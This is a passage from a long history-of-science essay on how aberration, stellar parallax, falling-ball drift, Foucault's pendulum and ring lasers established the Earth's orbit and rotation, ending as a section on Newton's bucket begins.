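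Earlier observers had been in a worse position because aberration is much larger than parallax. *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars* (2012) explains that aberration accounts for the movements of the Pole Star that Jean Picard and John Flamsteed had seen, but not for Hooke's measurements.

### What aberration proved

Bradley admitted that opponents of Copernicus could still argue from the absence of detected parallax that the Earth was at rest. He added that they could also reject his explanation of aberration, but only by denying that light takes time to travel, which he expected few astronomers to do.

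Bradley observed a yearly change in the stars' apparent positions, which occurs because the Earth's velocity in March differs from its velocity in September by about 60 kilometres a second. Aberration does not reveal the Earth's total speed through space, because if the Earth always moved at the same speed in the same direction, every star would stay permanently shifted and nobody would notice. The yearly change counts against any system in which the Earth stays in one place, including the semi-Tychonic one, because daily rotation alone does not produce a yearly shift of this size.

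In Tycho's own version the stars have no yearly motion, so they should show no yearly shift of any kind. A follower of Tycho could have reproduced Bradley's observations by making the whole sphere of stars travel around a small circle once a year. With the stars at 14,000 Earth radii, the distance Kepler gave for Tycho's system, the circle would need a radius of only 1.4 Earth radii. But this works only if all the stars are at the same distance, since a star ten times farther away would need a circle ten times as large. Nothing in Tycho's system explains why the sphere should move this way, or why the size of the shift should agree with the speed of light found from Jupiter's moons. A Copernican can calculate that size from the Earth's motion and Rømer's delay.

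The full change of coordinates, in which the Earth stays still and every star shares the Sun's yearly motion, is harder to rule out. Moving the stars alone reproduces only parallax, because each star travels around a circle 1 AU in radius that looks smaller the farther away the star is, whereas aberration is the same for all of them. To reproduce aberration, the change of coordinates must also apply to the light travelling from the stars. A ray that is straight in the Copernican system then follows a corkscrew path 1 AU in radius, turning once a year. Light from Gamma Draconis takes about 154 years to arrive, so it makes about 154 turns, all in step with the Sun.

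No observation of the stars can exclude this account, because it is the Copernican description rewritten with the Earth at rest. But it replaces a simple law for light with one in which every ray in the universe swerves together once a year for no physical reason. The extra force that Newton's dynamics requires to keep the Earth at rest has the same weakness. Bradley's result therefore strengthened Newton's argument with evidence from light that does not depend on gravity.

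### Manfredi in Bologna

Eustachio Manfredi, an astronomer in Bologna, had been looking for parallax since 1707, longer than Bradley. According to MacTutor, two of his sisters assisted him. He had found small yearly shifts and knew that they were not parallax, but he could not explain them. He collected his results in a pamphlet of 1722, which according to the Museo della Specola, the city's observatory museum, became the first part of his book *De annuis inerrantium stellarum aberrationibus* (*On the Yearly Aberrations of the Fixed Stars*). The book came out in 1729, the same year as Bradley's letter.

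Astronomers took the word "aberration" from Manfredi's title. Bradley had called the effect only a "new discovered Motion", but by 1747 he was using Manfredi's word too.

Manfredi tested Bradley's theory, and Gualandi and Bònoli credit him with its first observational confirmation. He still did not endorse a moving Earth. A biography on MacTutor says he considered Bradley's explanation insufficiently tested and believed all his life that the Earth was at rest. The University of Bologna says instead that he could not tie himself too closely to heliocentrism because Bologna belonged to the Papal States.

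Both reasons are plausible, and Manfredi's published work can't settle the matter, because the general ban on Copernican books remained in force until 1757. Bradley had separated the rule for the stars' motions from its cause, and claimed that his observations established the rule even if readers rejected the cause. Manfredi could therefore confirm the rule and withhold judgement on the cause, which was reasonable scientific caution in 1729. But a lifelong belief in a resting Earth would have needed another explanation for the yearly shift, and he had none.

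### Airy's telescope full of water

In 1871 Airy, the Astronomer Royal, put about 90 centimetres of water in a telescope tube at Greenwich and observed Gamma Draconis, the star Bradley had observed. Boscovich had proposed the test in the eighteenth century. Airy found the same aberration as without the water, although Bradley's explanation seems to imply that the telescope should lean farther. Light travels only about three quarters as fast in water as in air, so the Earth has more time to carry the telescope sideways. On this simple reasoning, the tilt should grow from 20.5 arcseconds to about 27, and bending at the water's surface would increase it further.

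Airy still saw the star make its full yearly swing, which a resting Earth does not explain, with or without water in the tube. His null result was about how light behaves in moving water, although it can look like evidence that the telescope was not moving.

The French physicist Augustin Fresnel had predicted it in 1818. He thought a moving transparent substance partly carries light along with it. For water, the light picks up a fraction 1 − (¾)², or about 44 per cent, of the water's speed, which is exactly enough to cancel the extra tilt. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed this partial dragging in 1851 by sending light through flowing water.

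It is easier to see why the water makes no difference if we consider an observer moving with the telescope. For this observer, the tube and the water are at rest, and the starlight arrives already tilted by 20.5 arcseconds. The observer points the telescope along the arriving light, so the light meets the water's surface at a right angle and passes through without bending.

### The solar system's own acceleration

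In 1833, Airy's predecessor John Pond suggested that aberration could also reveal whether the Sun is accelerating. The Sun's motion through space shifts the apparent positions of the stars, but if its velocity is constant, the shift is constant too and nobody can detect it. If the Sun accelerates, the shift slowly changes, and all the stars seem to drift towards the point it is accelerating towards. Pond thought the idea had no practical use for the time being, because the stars' own motions would hide the drift.

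Quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, solve that problem because they are too far away for their own motions to show. Radio astronomers first claimed to detect the drift in 2011, using 555 radio sources and 20 years of observations. Gaia Collaboration, Klioner and colleagues (2020) then measured it in visible light in *Gaia Early Data Release 3*, using about 1.6 million quasar-like sources observed by Gaia, a European space telescope. The drift was 5.05 ± 0.35 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond) a year. At that rate, a quasar takes about 200,000 years to move one arcsecond.

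The drift equals the acceleration divided by the speed of light, just as Bradley's angle equals the Earth's velocity divided by the speed of light. The result corresponds to an acceleration of 2.32 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second per second, roughly towards the centre of the Galaxy, which agrees well with models of the Galaxy's gravity. The Earth's acceleration towards the Sun is about 25 million times as large.

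The size of the drift is less certain than the quoted error suggests. Makarov (2026), in *A posteriori correction of Gaia CRF proper motions using conditional probability*, reanalysed 284,639 of the quasars and got 3.35 ± 0.72 microarcseconds a year. When he corrected each quasar's motion for the error in its measured parallax (the true parallax should be practically zero), the result rose to 5.59 ± 0.73. He warns that this mainly shows how sensitive the measurement is to such corrections, and does not independently confirm the earlier figure.

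Longer observations should reduce the uncertainty, and the Gaia Collaboration expected later catalogues to bring it well below 0.1 microarcseconds a year. The fourth Gaia catalogue, released on 2 December 2026, draws on 66 months of data, according to Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026). ESA's *Gaia DR4 papers* lists an accompanying study on the motions of quasars.

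## Why stellar parallax was not measured until 1838

It took astronomers 109 years after Bradley's letter to measure the stellar parallax he had been looking for. Three of them then succeeded within about three years, each with a different star. Parallax was hard to measure because the angle is tiny and several larger effects hide it. Until someone measured it, opponents of Copernicus could argue that it was missing because the Earth does not move, though this argument was much stronger in Tycho's time than in Bradley's.

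A star's distance follows directly from its annual parallax:

distance in parsecs = 1 ÷ parallax in arcseconds

A parsec is 206,265 AU, or 3.26 light-years. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, has a parallax of about 0.75 arcseconds, so it is 1.3 parsecs away. Every other star Bradley could have chosen has a smaller parallax.

### Larger effects that hid the parallax

Measurements of a star's position mix its parallax with larger shifts. Proper motion (the star's own movement across the sky) and precession are fairly easy to separate from parallax because they carry the star steadily in one direction, while parallax moves it back and forth. Halley discovered proper motion in 1718 by finding that Aldebaran, Arcturus and Sirius had moved by large fractions of a degree since antiquity. Nutation also moves a star back and forth, but over 18 years rather than the one year of parallax.

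Errors that repeat every year can be mistaken for parallax. Aberration shifts the apparent positions of stars by up to 20.5 arcseconds, so nobody could trust a small parallax until Bradley had explained aberration. Refraction makes a star halfway up the sky appear about 58 arcseconds too high. Cold air bends light more, so if the air is 20°C colder in winter, this shift grows by about 7 per cent, or 4 arcseconds. The telescope also sags under its own weight, and its metal parts expand and contract with the seasons.

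The table lists the main attempts. The last three succeeded: Thomas Henderson's at the Cape of Good Hope, Wilhelm Struve's at Dorpat (now Tartu, Estonia) and Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel's at Königsberg in Prussia.

| Observer | Date | Target | Typical error (arcseconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 1580s and 1590s | Various stars | 20 to 60 | No parallax |
| Hooke | 1669 to 1674 | Gamma Draconis | About 30 | False claim of about 30 arcseconds |
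| Flamsteed | 1690s | Pole Star | 10 to 20 | Aberration, mistaken for parallax |
| Bradley | 1725 to 1729 | Gamma Draconis | About 1 | Parallax below 0.5 arcseconds |
| William Herschel | From about 1780 | Double stars | Measured gaps, not places | No parallax |
| Piazzi, Calandrelli, Brinkley | Early 1800s | Bright stars | About 1 | False claims |
| Henderson | 1832 to 1833 | Alpha Centauri | 0.45 | Parallax detected |
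| Struve | 1835 to 1838 | Vega | 0.23 | Parallax detected |
| Bessel | 1837 to 1838 | 61 Cygni | 0.14 | Parallax detected |

Hooke cut a hole in the roof of his apartment to watch Gamma Draconis pass overhead, and in 1674 he announced that he had proved the Copernican system. Vanin thinks Hooke probably saw aberration rather than parallax. The dates of the observations are evidence against this, because between July and October parallax moves the star south, but aberration leaves it farther north. Hooke's result was probably a measurement error.

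In the early nineteenth century, instruments were approaching an accuracy of one arcsecond, and false claims of parallax became more common. *The History of Astrometry* lists six astronomers who announced one, including Giuseppe Piazzi in Palermo, Calandrelli in Rome and John Brinkley in Dublin. Brinkley claimed parallaxes of an arcsecond or more for Vega and several other bright stars. Pond could not detect them at Greenwich, and the two men argued for more than a decade. Pond was right, since Vega's parallax is only 0.13 arcseconds.

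### What the missing parallax showed

Astronomers explained the failure to find parallax in three ways:

- **The Earth is at rest.** Tycho, Locher and Riccioli held this view.
- **The stars are extremely far away.** Copernicus wrote that they are "at an immense height", in a passage quoted by Graney and Sipes (2009), in *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations*. Kepler agreed.
- **The measurements were too coarse.** Galileo wrote in the *Dialogue* that if anyone had looked for parallax, they had not looked with enough accuracy. Hooke thought he could do better.

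A Copernican could combine the second and third explanations, because a parallax smaller than the observer's error cannot be detected. This reply was weak because it could explain any failure to find parallax. However accurate the instruments became, a Copernican could claim that the stars were farther away. To judge whether the missing parallax was surprising, astronomers needed an estimate of the stars' distances that did not depend on parallax.

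Astronomers could estimate a star's distance from its brightness by assuming that it gives out as much light as the Sun. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so comparing their brightness shows how much farther away the star is. In his *Cosmotheoros* of 1698, Huygens described reducing the Sun's light with a tiny hole until it looked as bright as Sirius. He was then seeing 1/27,664 of the Sun's width, so he put Sirius at 27,664 AU. That distance implies a parallax of 206,265 ÷ 27,664, or about 7.5 arcseconds.

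The Sun's brightness makes it hard to compare directly with a star. In 1668 the Scottish mathematician James Gregory avoided this problem by using Jupiter, which reflects a calculable share of sunlight, as an intermediate step. Newton used Saturn in the same way in his *System of the World*. He estimated that the Sun would look like a first-magnitude star at about 100,000 times Saturn's distance. That is roughly 950,000 AU, which gives a parallax of 0.2 arcseconds.

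These estimates changed how much parallax astronomers should have expected. If Huygens was right, Flamsteed's instruments could easily have missed the parallax of even the brightest star, but Bradley's were less likely to miss it. Gamma Draconis is about a thirtieth as bright as Sirius, so Huygens's method would put it about 5.5 times as far away, with a parallax of 1.4 arcseconds, well above Bradley's limit. But Bradley had found aberration in the same observations, so it was sensible to conclude that Huygens had put the stars too near. At Newton's distances, Bradley should have seen no parallax.

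The absence of parallax is evidence for a stationary Earth only if a moving Earth would probably have produced detectable parallax. If the stars were as far away as Newton thought, both theories predicted that Bradley would detect no parallax, so his result did not favour either.

A follower of Tycho could still reject the assumption that the stars are like the Sun. It is also inaccurate for Sirius, which emits about 23 times as much light as the Sun. Huygens put Sirius about 20 times too near, partly for this reason and partly because he misjudged its brightness. But the assumption gave Copernicans a definite distance to test, which was better than saying only that the stars were far enough away.

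### Measuring one star against another

In the *Dialogue*, Galileo had suggested a way around most of the larger effects. A faint star that appears very close to a bright one may be much farther away. If it is, the bright star will shift more over the year, and the gap between them will change. An observer can measure this gap without knowing exactly where either star is in the sky.

Measuring the gap between two neighbouring stars works because refraction, aberration, precession and nutation move both stars almost equally. In one of Bessel's pairs, the stars were 462 arcseconds apart, so aberration changed the gap by at most 462 × 0.0000994, or 0.05 arcseconds, although it shifted each star by up to 20.5 arcseconds. However, the observer measures only the difference between the two parallaxes, which is zero if the stars are equally far away.

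William Herschel failed to measure parallax for this reason. He searched for suitable pairs and found almost 1,000 double stars, but many were real companions at the same distance. The English clergyman John Michell had already argued in 1767 that there were too many close pairs for them all to be chance alignments. In 1803 Herschel reported that six pairs had changed in ways that suggested the stars were orbiting each other, which was the first evidence that gravity acts between stars.

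Astronomers also wasted time on stars that were too far away. In 1837 Struve suggested three signs that a star was near: it is bright, it has a large proper motion, or it belongs to a pair whose stars look far apart for the time they take to orbit. The last sign follows from Newton's dynamics. The two stars of 61 Cygni take about 700 years to orbit each other. If their combined mass equals the Sun's, by the harmonic law they are about 79 AU apart. Bessel saw them 16 arcseconds apart, which would place them 79 ÷ 16, or 4.9, parsecs away. Their parallax should therefore be about 0.2 arcseconds, though this estimate is rough because the orbit may be tilted.

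### Bessel's measurement of 61 Cygni

Bessel chose 61 Cygni because its extremely large proper motion suggested that it was near, and because he could observe it all year from Königsberg. He had tried to find its parallax as early as 1812 but needed a better telescope, which he later got from a design by Joseph Fraunhofer, the leading telescope maker. Struve's tentative result for Vega in 1837 encouraged Bessel to start an intensive series of observations.

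His telescope was a heliometer, an instrument originally meant for measuring the width of the Sun. Its main lens, 16 centimetres across, is split into two halves that slide along each other, and each half forms its own image of the sky. The observer slides one half until the image of one star lies on top of that of the other, then reads from a fine screw how far it has moved, which gives the angle between the stars.

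Bessel measured the angular distance from the midpoint of 61 Cygni's two stars to each of two fainter stars nearby, about 100 times each. The faint stars lay in directions almost at right angles to each other from 61 Cygni, so parallax should make the two distances peak roughly three months apart. An error caused by temperature would affect both distances in the same season, so comparing them helped Bessel tell such an error from parallax.

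In 1838 Friedrich Bessel announced a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni, which put it 3.2 parsecs away. According to *The History of Astrometry*, other astronomers believed him because the gaps between 61 Cygni and its comparison stars changed over the year as expected from the Earth's orbit.

### Whose detection was secure

In *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, Reid and Menten (2020) reanalysed the original data with modern methods. The figure after each ± sign is the estimated error, and a secure result should be several times larger than its error.

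| Result | Published parallax (arcseconds) | Reanalysis | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struve, Vega, 1837 | 0.125 ± 0.055 | 0.129 ± 0.082 | 0.130 |
| Bessel, 61 Cygni, 1838 | 0.314 ± 0.020 | 0.313 ± 0.020 | 0.286 |
| Henderson, Alpha Centauri, 1839 to 1840 | 1.06 ± 0.12 | 1.09 ± 0.15 | 0.755 |
| Struve, Vega, 1840 | 0.261 ± 0.025 | 0.271 ± 0.045 | 0.130 |

Struve's 1837 value for Vega's parallax was almost exactly right, but by luck. He had measured both the distance and the direction from Vega to a faint star, and his value combined the two. Reid and Menten find that the distances alone give a parallax of 0.252 arcseconds, while the directions alone give −0.225, and a negative parallax is physically impossible. With a realistic error, the combined parallax is only 1.6 times its uncertainty, so it was not a secure detection.

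Struve then collected more observations, stopped using the directions and got twice the correct value. He said the directions were less accurate, but Reid and Menten find them about as precise as the distances. They suspect he stopped trusting the directions because these did not show a clear parallax. Using both the distances and the directions, and allowing for changes in temperature, Reid and Menten get 0.151 ± 0.058 arcseconds, which agrees with the modern value but is a weak detection.

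Bessel's result was much more secure, at nearly 16 times its stated error, but his two comparison stars disagreed. One gave a parallax of 0.369 arcseconds and the other gave 0.260, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. Bessel suggested that the second star might have a noticeable parallax of its own, but Gaia has since shown that both stars are too far away for that. Reid and Menten blame temperature, which John Herschel had already worried about when he translated Bessel's announcement into English. The measurements from the second star tend to be too small in winter and too large in summer.

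In 1840 Bessel published more data and formulas for how a larger temperature correction would change his results. If the correction is large enough to make the combined parallax 0.286, the two comparison stars give 0.270 and 0.297, which agree within their errors. Reid and Menten chose the correction to match the modern parallax, so this does not prove that temperature was the cause, but it shows that one plausible error can explain both the disagreement between the stars and Bessel's slightly high result.

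Henderson had made his observations first, in 1832 and 1833, but did not work out the parallax until after he returned to Britain. He measured the absolute position of Alpha Centauri, so he had to correct for the full effect of aberration. Reid and Menten find that his parallax is about seven times its error, even with a more realistic estimate of the error. It is also too large by about 0.3 arcseconds, which suggests that some systematic error remained. (Accounts differ on what he published: *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) gives both 1.16 and 1.26 arcseconds.)

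Reid and Menten conclude that Bessel, Struve and Henderson all detected parallax with reasonable confidence. That seems generous to Struve, because his result depends heavily on the temperature correction. Henderson was the first to collect data containing a convincing parallax, but Bessel deserves the usual credit because he was the first to analyse his data and publish a convincing result.

### What changed in 1838

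By 1838 few astronomers still doubted that the Earth orbits the Sun. In 1841 John Herschel presented Bessel with the Royal Astronomical Society's gold medal and praised him for measuring the depth of space. He compared the result to a sailor's sounding line that "had at last touched bottom".

Bessel's measurement added to the case against Tycho. After Bradley, a follower of Tycho could reproduce aberration by moving the whole sphere of stars around a small circle each year. That motion cannot reproduce Bessel's result, because 61 Cygni moves relative to its neighbours. To reproduce it with the Earth at rest, every star must share the Sun's yearly motion, which is the heliocentric system described in Earth-centred coordinates.

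Parallax also let astronomers test the distances they had estimated from brightness. Newton's estimate of 0.2 arcseconds was within a factor of four of the true values for Vega, Sirius and Alpha Centauri. But the assumption behind the brightness estimates, that all stars are equally luminous, was wrong. Vega is one of the brightest stars in the sky and 61 Cygni is barely visible to the naked eye, yet Vega is more than twice as far away.

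### Gaia and the remaining errors

Progress after Bessel was slow, and in 1901 the Dutch astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn could list only 58 parallaxes. Photography raised the total to almost 2,000 by 1924, but the atmosphere limited what observers on the ground could measure.

The Gaia space telescope has measured parallaxes for more than a billion stars. Its fourth catalogue, released in December 2026, gives positions, motions and other properties for nearly two billion stars, according to ESA's *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*.

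ESA's *Expected Science Performance for the nominal and the extended mission* predicted in 2020 that the catalogue's parallax errors would be about 10 microarcseconds for stars of magnitude 13, far too faint for the naked eye, and 462 for stars of magnitude 20. Sahlmann (2025), Gaia's project scientist, reported before the release that the precision had met or exceeded expectations. An error of 10 microarcseconds is 2,000 times smaller than Bessel's and makes the distance of a star 10,000 parsecs away uncertain by about 10 per cent.

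Systematic errors are harder to reduce. *Refining the Gaia DR3 Parallax Zero-point* (2026) reports that parallaxes in Gaia's third catalogue are offset by about −17 microarcseconds on average. Quasars reveal this offset because their true parallaxes are practically zero. The offset matters for the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 50,000 parsecs away, because its parallax is only about 20 microarcseconds. The fourth catalogue is the first to map this galaxy's three-dimensional shape directly from parallaxes.

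One known source of error is a slight change in the angle between Gaia's two lines of sight as the spacecraft spins. ESA hopes calibration will eventually reduce such errors to 1 microarcsecond. Gaia stopped observing in January 2025, and ESA expects the final catalogue around the end of the decade, according to its article *Last starlight for ground-breaking Gaia*. Vega and Alpha Centauri are too bright for Gaia to measure precisely, so their modern parallaxes come from Hipparcos, an earlier European satellite.

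## How the Earth's rotation was settled separately (1651 to 1851)

Bessel's parallax was evidence that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it had no bearing on whether the Earth spins, because an Earth that never turned on its axis would produce the same parallax. An astronomer could also follow Longomontanus and accept that the Earth turned daily while denying that it orbited the Sun. The evidence for the spin came mostly from experiments on the ground, and an opponent of Copernicus proposed some of the best ones.

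### Riccioli's cannon and the falling ball

Riccioli accepted that birds and clouds share the Earth's motion, so a spinning Earth would not leave them behind. His better argument was that different parts of a spinning Earth would move at different speeds. The top of a tower is farther from the Earth's axis than the foot, so it would move faster. A ball dropped from the top would keep the extra speed and land slightly to the east. The ground would also move more slowly nearer the poles, so a cannonball fired north would drift to the east of its target.

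Graney (2010), in *The Coriolis Effect Apparently Described in Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Arguments*, translates a version of the cannon argument by Riccioli's colleague Francesco Maria Grimaldi. A heavy ball covers 250 paces in two seconds, while the ground at the equator, by Riccioli's figures, moves 752. A ball fired at a target to the east hits it squarely, because the target moves exactly as the cannon does, but a ball fired at a target to the north should graze it or miss. Riccioli believed that skilled gunners could put a shot down the mouth of an enemy's cannon, so he thought they would have noticed the difference.

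The Copernicans replied that on a ship sailing east, a billiard ball struck towards the north still hits the next ball squarely. Riccioli correctly answered that the distances on a ship are too small for the effect to show. On a rotating body, velocity differs from place to place, so shared motion does not hide movement completely as it does in Galileo's cabin on a smoothly sailing ship, where everything has the same velocity.

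Riccioli wrongly assumed that gunners could have seen the effect. A ball fired north drifts sideways by *w* × distance × time × the sine of the latitude, where *w* is the Earth's rate of rotation, 0.0000729 radians a second. Grimaldi's 250 paces are about 370 metres, so at Bologna the drift over a two-second flight is 0.0000729 × 370 × 2 × 0.70, or about 4 centimetres. Even a gunner who could hit the mouth of a cannon would not have noticed that. Galileo had given a similar reply about shots fired east and west, which should strike slightly high and slightly low respectively. He put the error at about an inch in 500 yards, when a cannon was accurate to a yard at best.

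Physicists now call the sideways drift the Coriolis effect, after Gaspard-Gustave de Coriolis, who described it mathematically in 1835. *The Coriolis Effect Further Described in the Seventeenth Century* (Graney 2016) shows that Dechales also made the argument in his 1674 textbook, with clear diagrams of the tower and the cannon. Both Jesuits correctly described the drift a spinning Earth would cause, and took the fact that no one had reported it as evidence that the Earth was at rest.

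### Newton's proposal and Hooke's trials

On 28 November 1679 Newton suggested to Hooke that someone should test the Earth's rotation by dropping a ball. Most people thought that on a moving Earth the ball would land to the west. Newton explained why it should land to the east, and thought a drop of 20 or 30 yards "may be enough to determine the matter of fact". Newton may have got the idea from a published report of the dispute over Riccioli's argument (Mantovani 2019, *Before Foucault*).

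Hooke expected the ball to land to the south-east. In January 1680 he made three trials outdoors, and each time it landed at least a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) in that direction. The distances all differed, and he admitted that he didn't know which was true. After two more trials indoors he wrote in his diary, "Diurnal motion of Earth established".

Graney counts Hooke's test as a failure, and the size of the effect supports him. Even a 30-yard drop in London should move the ball only about 2 millimetres east and hardly at all south. Hooke was probably measuring draughts or small pushes at the moment of release.

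### Slow clocks and a flattened Earth

Clocks gave better evidence. In 1672 and 1673 the French astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock set in Paris ran slow at Cayenne, near the equator. Gravity is weaker there, so a pendulum that beats seconds has to be shorter. A formula that the German physicist Ferdinand Reich later took from Edward Sabine's measurements gives its length as 39.015 inches at the equator, 39.130 at the latitude of Paris and 39.218 at the poles. A clock regulated in Paris should therefore lose about two minutes a day at Cayenne.

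Newton attributed the difference to the Earth's rotation. A body on the equator moves in a circle at 465 metres a second, which requires an acceleration of 465² ÷ 6,378,000, or 0.034 metres per second per second. Providing this acceleration takes about 0.35 per cent of gravity, and only the rest acts as weight. The pendulum lengths imply a total difference in weight of 0.52 per cent between the poles and the equator. The remainder arises because rotation makes the Earth bulge, so the surface at the equator is farther from the centre.

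French followers of Descartes disputed the bulge, so the Académie Royale des Sciences sent expeditions to Peru in 1735 and Lapland in 1736 to measure it. A flattened globe curves less near the poles, so a traveller there has to go farther to change latitude by one degree. The degree in Lapland was indeed longer. By modern measurements, the Earth's radius is 21 kilometres greater at the equator than at the poles.

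Mantovani calls the Earth's flattening at the poles indirect proof of its rotation. Someone who believed in a resting Earth could say that it had been made that shape, but the oceans would then be hard to explain. The poles are 21 kilometres nearer the Earth's centre than the equator is, so without the rotation, water would run from the equator towards the poles.

### How far a falling ball should drift

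Newton's simple method overestimates the eastward drift. At the equator, the top of a tower of height *h* moves faster than the foot by *w* × *h*, where *w* is the Earth's angular speed. Multiplying this difference by the time of the fall, *t*, gives an estimated drift of *w* × *h* × *t*. Since *h* is ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the estimate is ½*wgt*³.

But the rotation carries the ball east as it falls, and gravity always pulls towards the Earth's centre. The direction of the pull therefore turns slightly, and it begins to slow the ball's eastward motion. This reduces the drift by one sixth of *wgt*³, leaving one third. Away from the equator the tower is closer to the axis, which brings in the latitude:

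eastward drift = ⅓ × *w* × *g* × *t*³ × cos(latitude)

Pierre-Simon Laplace in France and Carl Friedrich Gauss in Germany worked out the correct theory at almost the same time. Laplace published it in 1803, after the experiments had begun.

### Dropping balls in towers and mines

Between 1790 and 1792 Giambattista Guglielmini dropped lead balls inside the Asinelli Tower in Bologna, where Riccioli had measured the acceleration of falling bodies. The German physicist Johann Friedrich Benzenberg repeated the experiment in a Hamburg church tower in 1802 and in a disused coal shaft at Schlebusch in 1804. Reich repeated it in 1831 in a much deeper mineshaft at Freiberg, in Saxony. The predictions in the table come from the formula above, and the reported figures come from Mantovani.

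| Experiment | Drop (metres) | Predicted drift east (mm) | Reported drift east (mm) | Reported drift south (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guglielmini, Bologna | 78.3 | 10.8 | 18.9 | 11.9 |
| Benzenberg, Hamburg | 76.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Benzenberg, Schlebusch | 84.4 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Reich, Freiberg | 158.5 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 4.4 |

(Other accounts put Benzenberg's drift at Schlebusch at about 11 millimetres.)

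Guglielmini's result agreed well with his own prediction of about 17 millimetres, but both numbers were wrong. His theory gave a drift 50% too large, and he did not use a plumb line to fix the point directly below the release until half a year after the drops. Churchmen in Rome were relying on this kind of evidence when they cited experiments with falling bodies in 1820.

For Reich's shaft, a fall of 158.5 metres without air resistance takes 5.68 seconds. The latitude is just under 51 degrees, so its cosine is 0.631:

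⅓ × 0.0000729 × 9.81 × 5.68³ × 0.631 = 0.0276 metres, or 27.6 millimetres

Reich's *Fallversuche über die Umdrehung der Erde* (*Drop Experiments on the Rotation of the Earth*) describes how hard it was to get an undisturbed fall. Water dripped down the shaft, so he had a wooden tube built from top to bottom and sealed its joints with clay. A candle held at an opening near the bottom burned steadily, but as soon as anyone opened the top, a draught blew the flame outwards.

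He released the balls in two ways. In one, pincers let go of a thread. In the other, he heated a metal ball in boiling water and set it on a ring slightly too small for it, so that it dropped through when it had cooled and shrunk. The balls left dents in a beech block, and he could measure the positions of the dents to within 0.2 millimetres at worst.

Finding the point directly below the release was harder. The plumb line hardly stayed still for a minute before it began to swing again in lines, circles and ellipses. Reich also had to hurry because the mine could not use the shaft during the experiments. He thought he could have done better with more time.

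Reich's average for 106 drops was within a millimetre of the prediction, but that agreement was partly luck. Gauss's formula gives a southward drift of about 0.004 millimetres, whereas Reich found 4.4. Something other than the Earth's rotation was therefore moving the average by several millimetres, and it could have affected the eastward drift just as much. An error of that size still can't account for an eastward drift of 28 millimetres. Guglielmini's eastward drift was less than twice his southward one, so his experiment was much weaker evidence.

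Mantovani adds that the landing points were often very scattered and that the experimenters lacked a good theory of errors to analyse them. The southward drift still puzzled physicists in 1902, when Edwin Hall dropped bronze balls 23 metres at Harvard and found a drift 500 times larger than Gauss's formula predicts.

### Foucault's pendulum

The Earth's rotation has only a few seconds to affect a falling ball, but its effect on a pendulum builds up as the pendulum keeps swinging. On 31 March 1851 Léon Foucault demonstrated the effect in the Panthéon in Paris with a heavy bob on a 67-metre wire.

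At the North Pole, a pendulum keeps swinging in the same direction relative to the stars while the ground turns underneath it. To someone standing on the ground, the swing seems to turn by 15 degrees an hour. At the equator it doesn't turn at all, because the ground there tips over towards the east without rotating about the vertical. In between, only the part of the Earth's rotation that is about the vertical counts:

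rate of turning = 15 degrees an hour × sin(latitude)

Paris is at 48.85 degrees north, so a pendulum's plane of swing turns there at 15 × 0.753, or 11.3 degrees an hour, and takes about 32 hours to complete a circle. A 67-metre pendulum takes 16.4 seconds to swing out and back. If it swings 3 metres to either side, its turning point moves sideways by nearly 3 millimetres each time. That is no more than a ball drifts in a fairly short fall, but the pendulum's shift adds up to about 59 centimetres after an hour.

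Others had come close to the discovery. Galileo's pupil Vincenzo Viviani noted in 1661 that pendulums hanging from a single thread always drifted in the same direction, but he never published the observation. In 1837 and 1838, Siméon-Denis Poisson studied how the Earth's rotation affects artillery shells and found that they should drift noticeably to the right in the northern hemisphere, as Riccioli had argued. Poisson included a short note on pendulums, which Mantovani thinks may have given Foucault the idea.

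Astronomers did not need the demonstration. Graney cites the historian Owen Gingerich's remark that scientists did not dance in the streets in 1851, because Newton had already settled the matter. But the earlier evidence was hard for anyone else to judge. To accept Reich's result, people had to trust his plumb line, his average and Laplace's mathematics. In the Panthéon they could watch the pendulum change direction themselves, and people in many other cities soon could too.

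The pendulum's rate of turning matched the Earth's daily rotation, which also accounted for the slow clocks, the bulge and the falling balls. An astronomer who kept the Earth completely still would have needed extra forces to explain them all. The pendulum did not settle what the Earth rotates relative to, a question the physicist Ernst Mach raised later.

### Measuring the rotation with lasers

Physicists can now measure the rotation in a closed room with a ring laser. Mirrors send two beams of light in opposite directions around the same closed path. If the ring turns, the beam going with the rotation has slightly farther to travel before it gets back to its starting point, and the other beam has less far to go. The two beams therefore have slightly different frequencies, and when they combine, their light grows brighter and dimmer at a rate equal to the difference. For a square ring lying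 flat, the rate is

side ÷ wavelength × *w* × sin(latitude)

This depends on latitude in the same way as Foucault's pendulum. In *First results of a high sensitivity and transportable Ring Laser Gyroscope*, Basti, Carelli and colleagues (2026) describe a ring in Pisa that has sides of 1.52 metres and uses red light of 632.8 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The ring stands on a steel table in a noisy laboratory. The formula gives 121 cycles a second, and they quote about 120. The frequency would be zero if the Earth did not turn.

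A larger ring at Wettzell in Bavaria, with sides of 4 metres, is far more precise. Schreiber, Hugentobler and colleagues ran it underground for 250 days and reported the results in *Gyroscope measurements of the precession and nutation of Earth’s axis* (2025). Its readings typically differed from the rotation calculated from satellites and distant radio sources by 48 parts in a billion, equivalent to about 4 milliseconds in the length of a day. The measurement was not quite independent, because they used an initial reading to fix the ring's exact tilt.

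The same measurements also revealed the precession of the Earth's axis, which takes nearly 26,000 years to complete one circuit. The axis moves only about 50 arcseconds a year, and the team had previously ignored this motion as too small to matter. When they left precession out this time, their calculations no longer matched the readings from the underground ring, and the mismatch rose and fell once a day.

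## Whether general relativity reopened the question (1883 to today)

A ring laser in a closed room shows that the Earth is turning, but not what it is turning relative to. Newton's answer was absolute space, which he thought would exist even if it were empty. His evidence was a bucket of water hanging from a twisted cord. When the bucket begins to spin, the water is still level, although the sides are moving past it. Later the water turns with the bucket, and its surface is concave even though it is at rest relative to the sides. Motion relative to the bucket therefore does not cause the curve, and Newton concluded that the water was rotating in absolute space.

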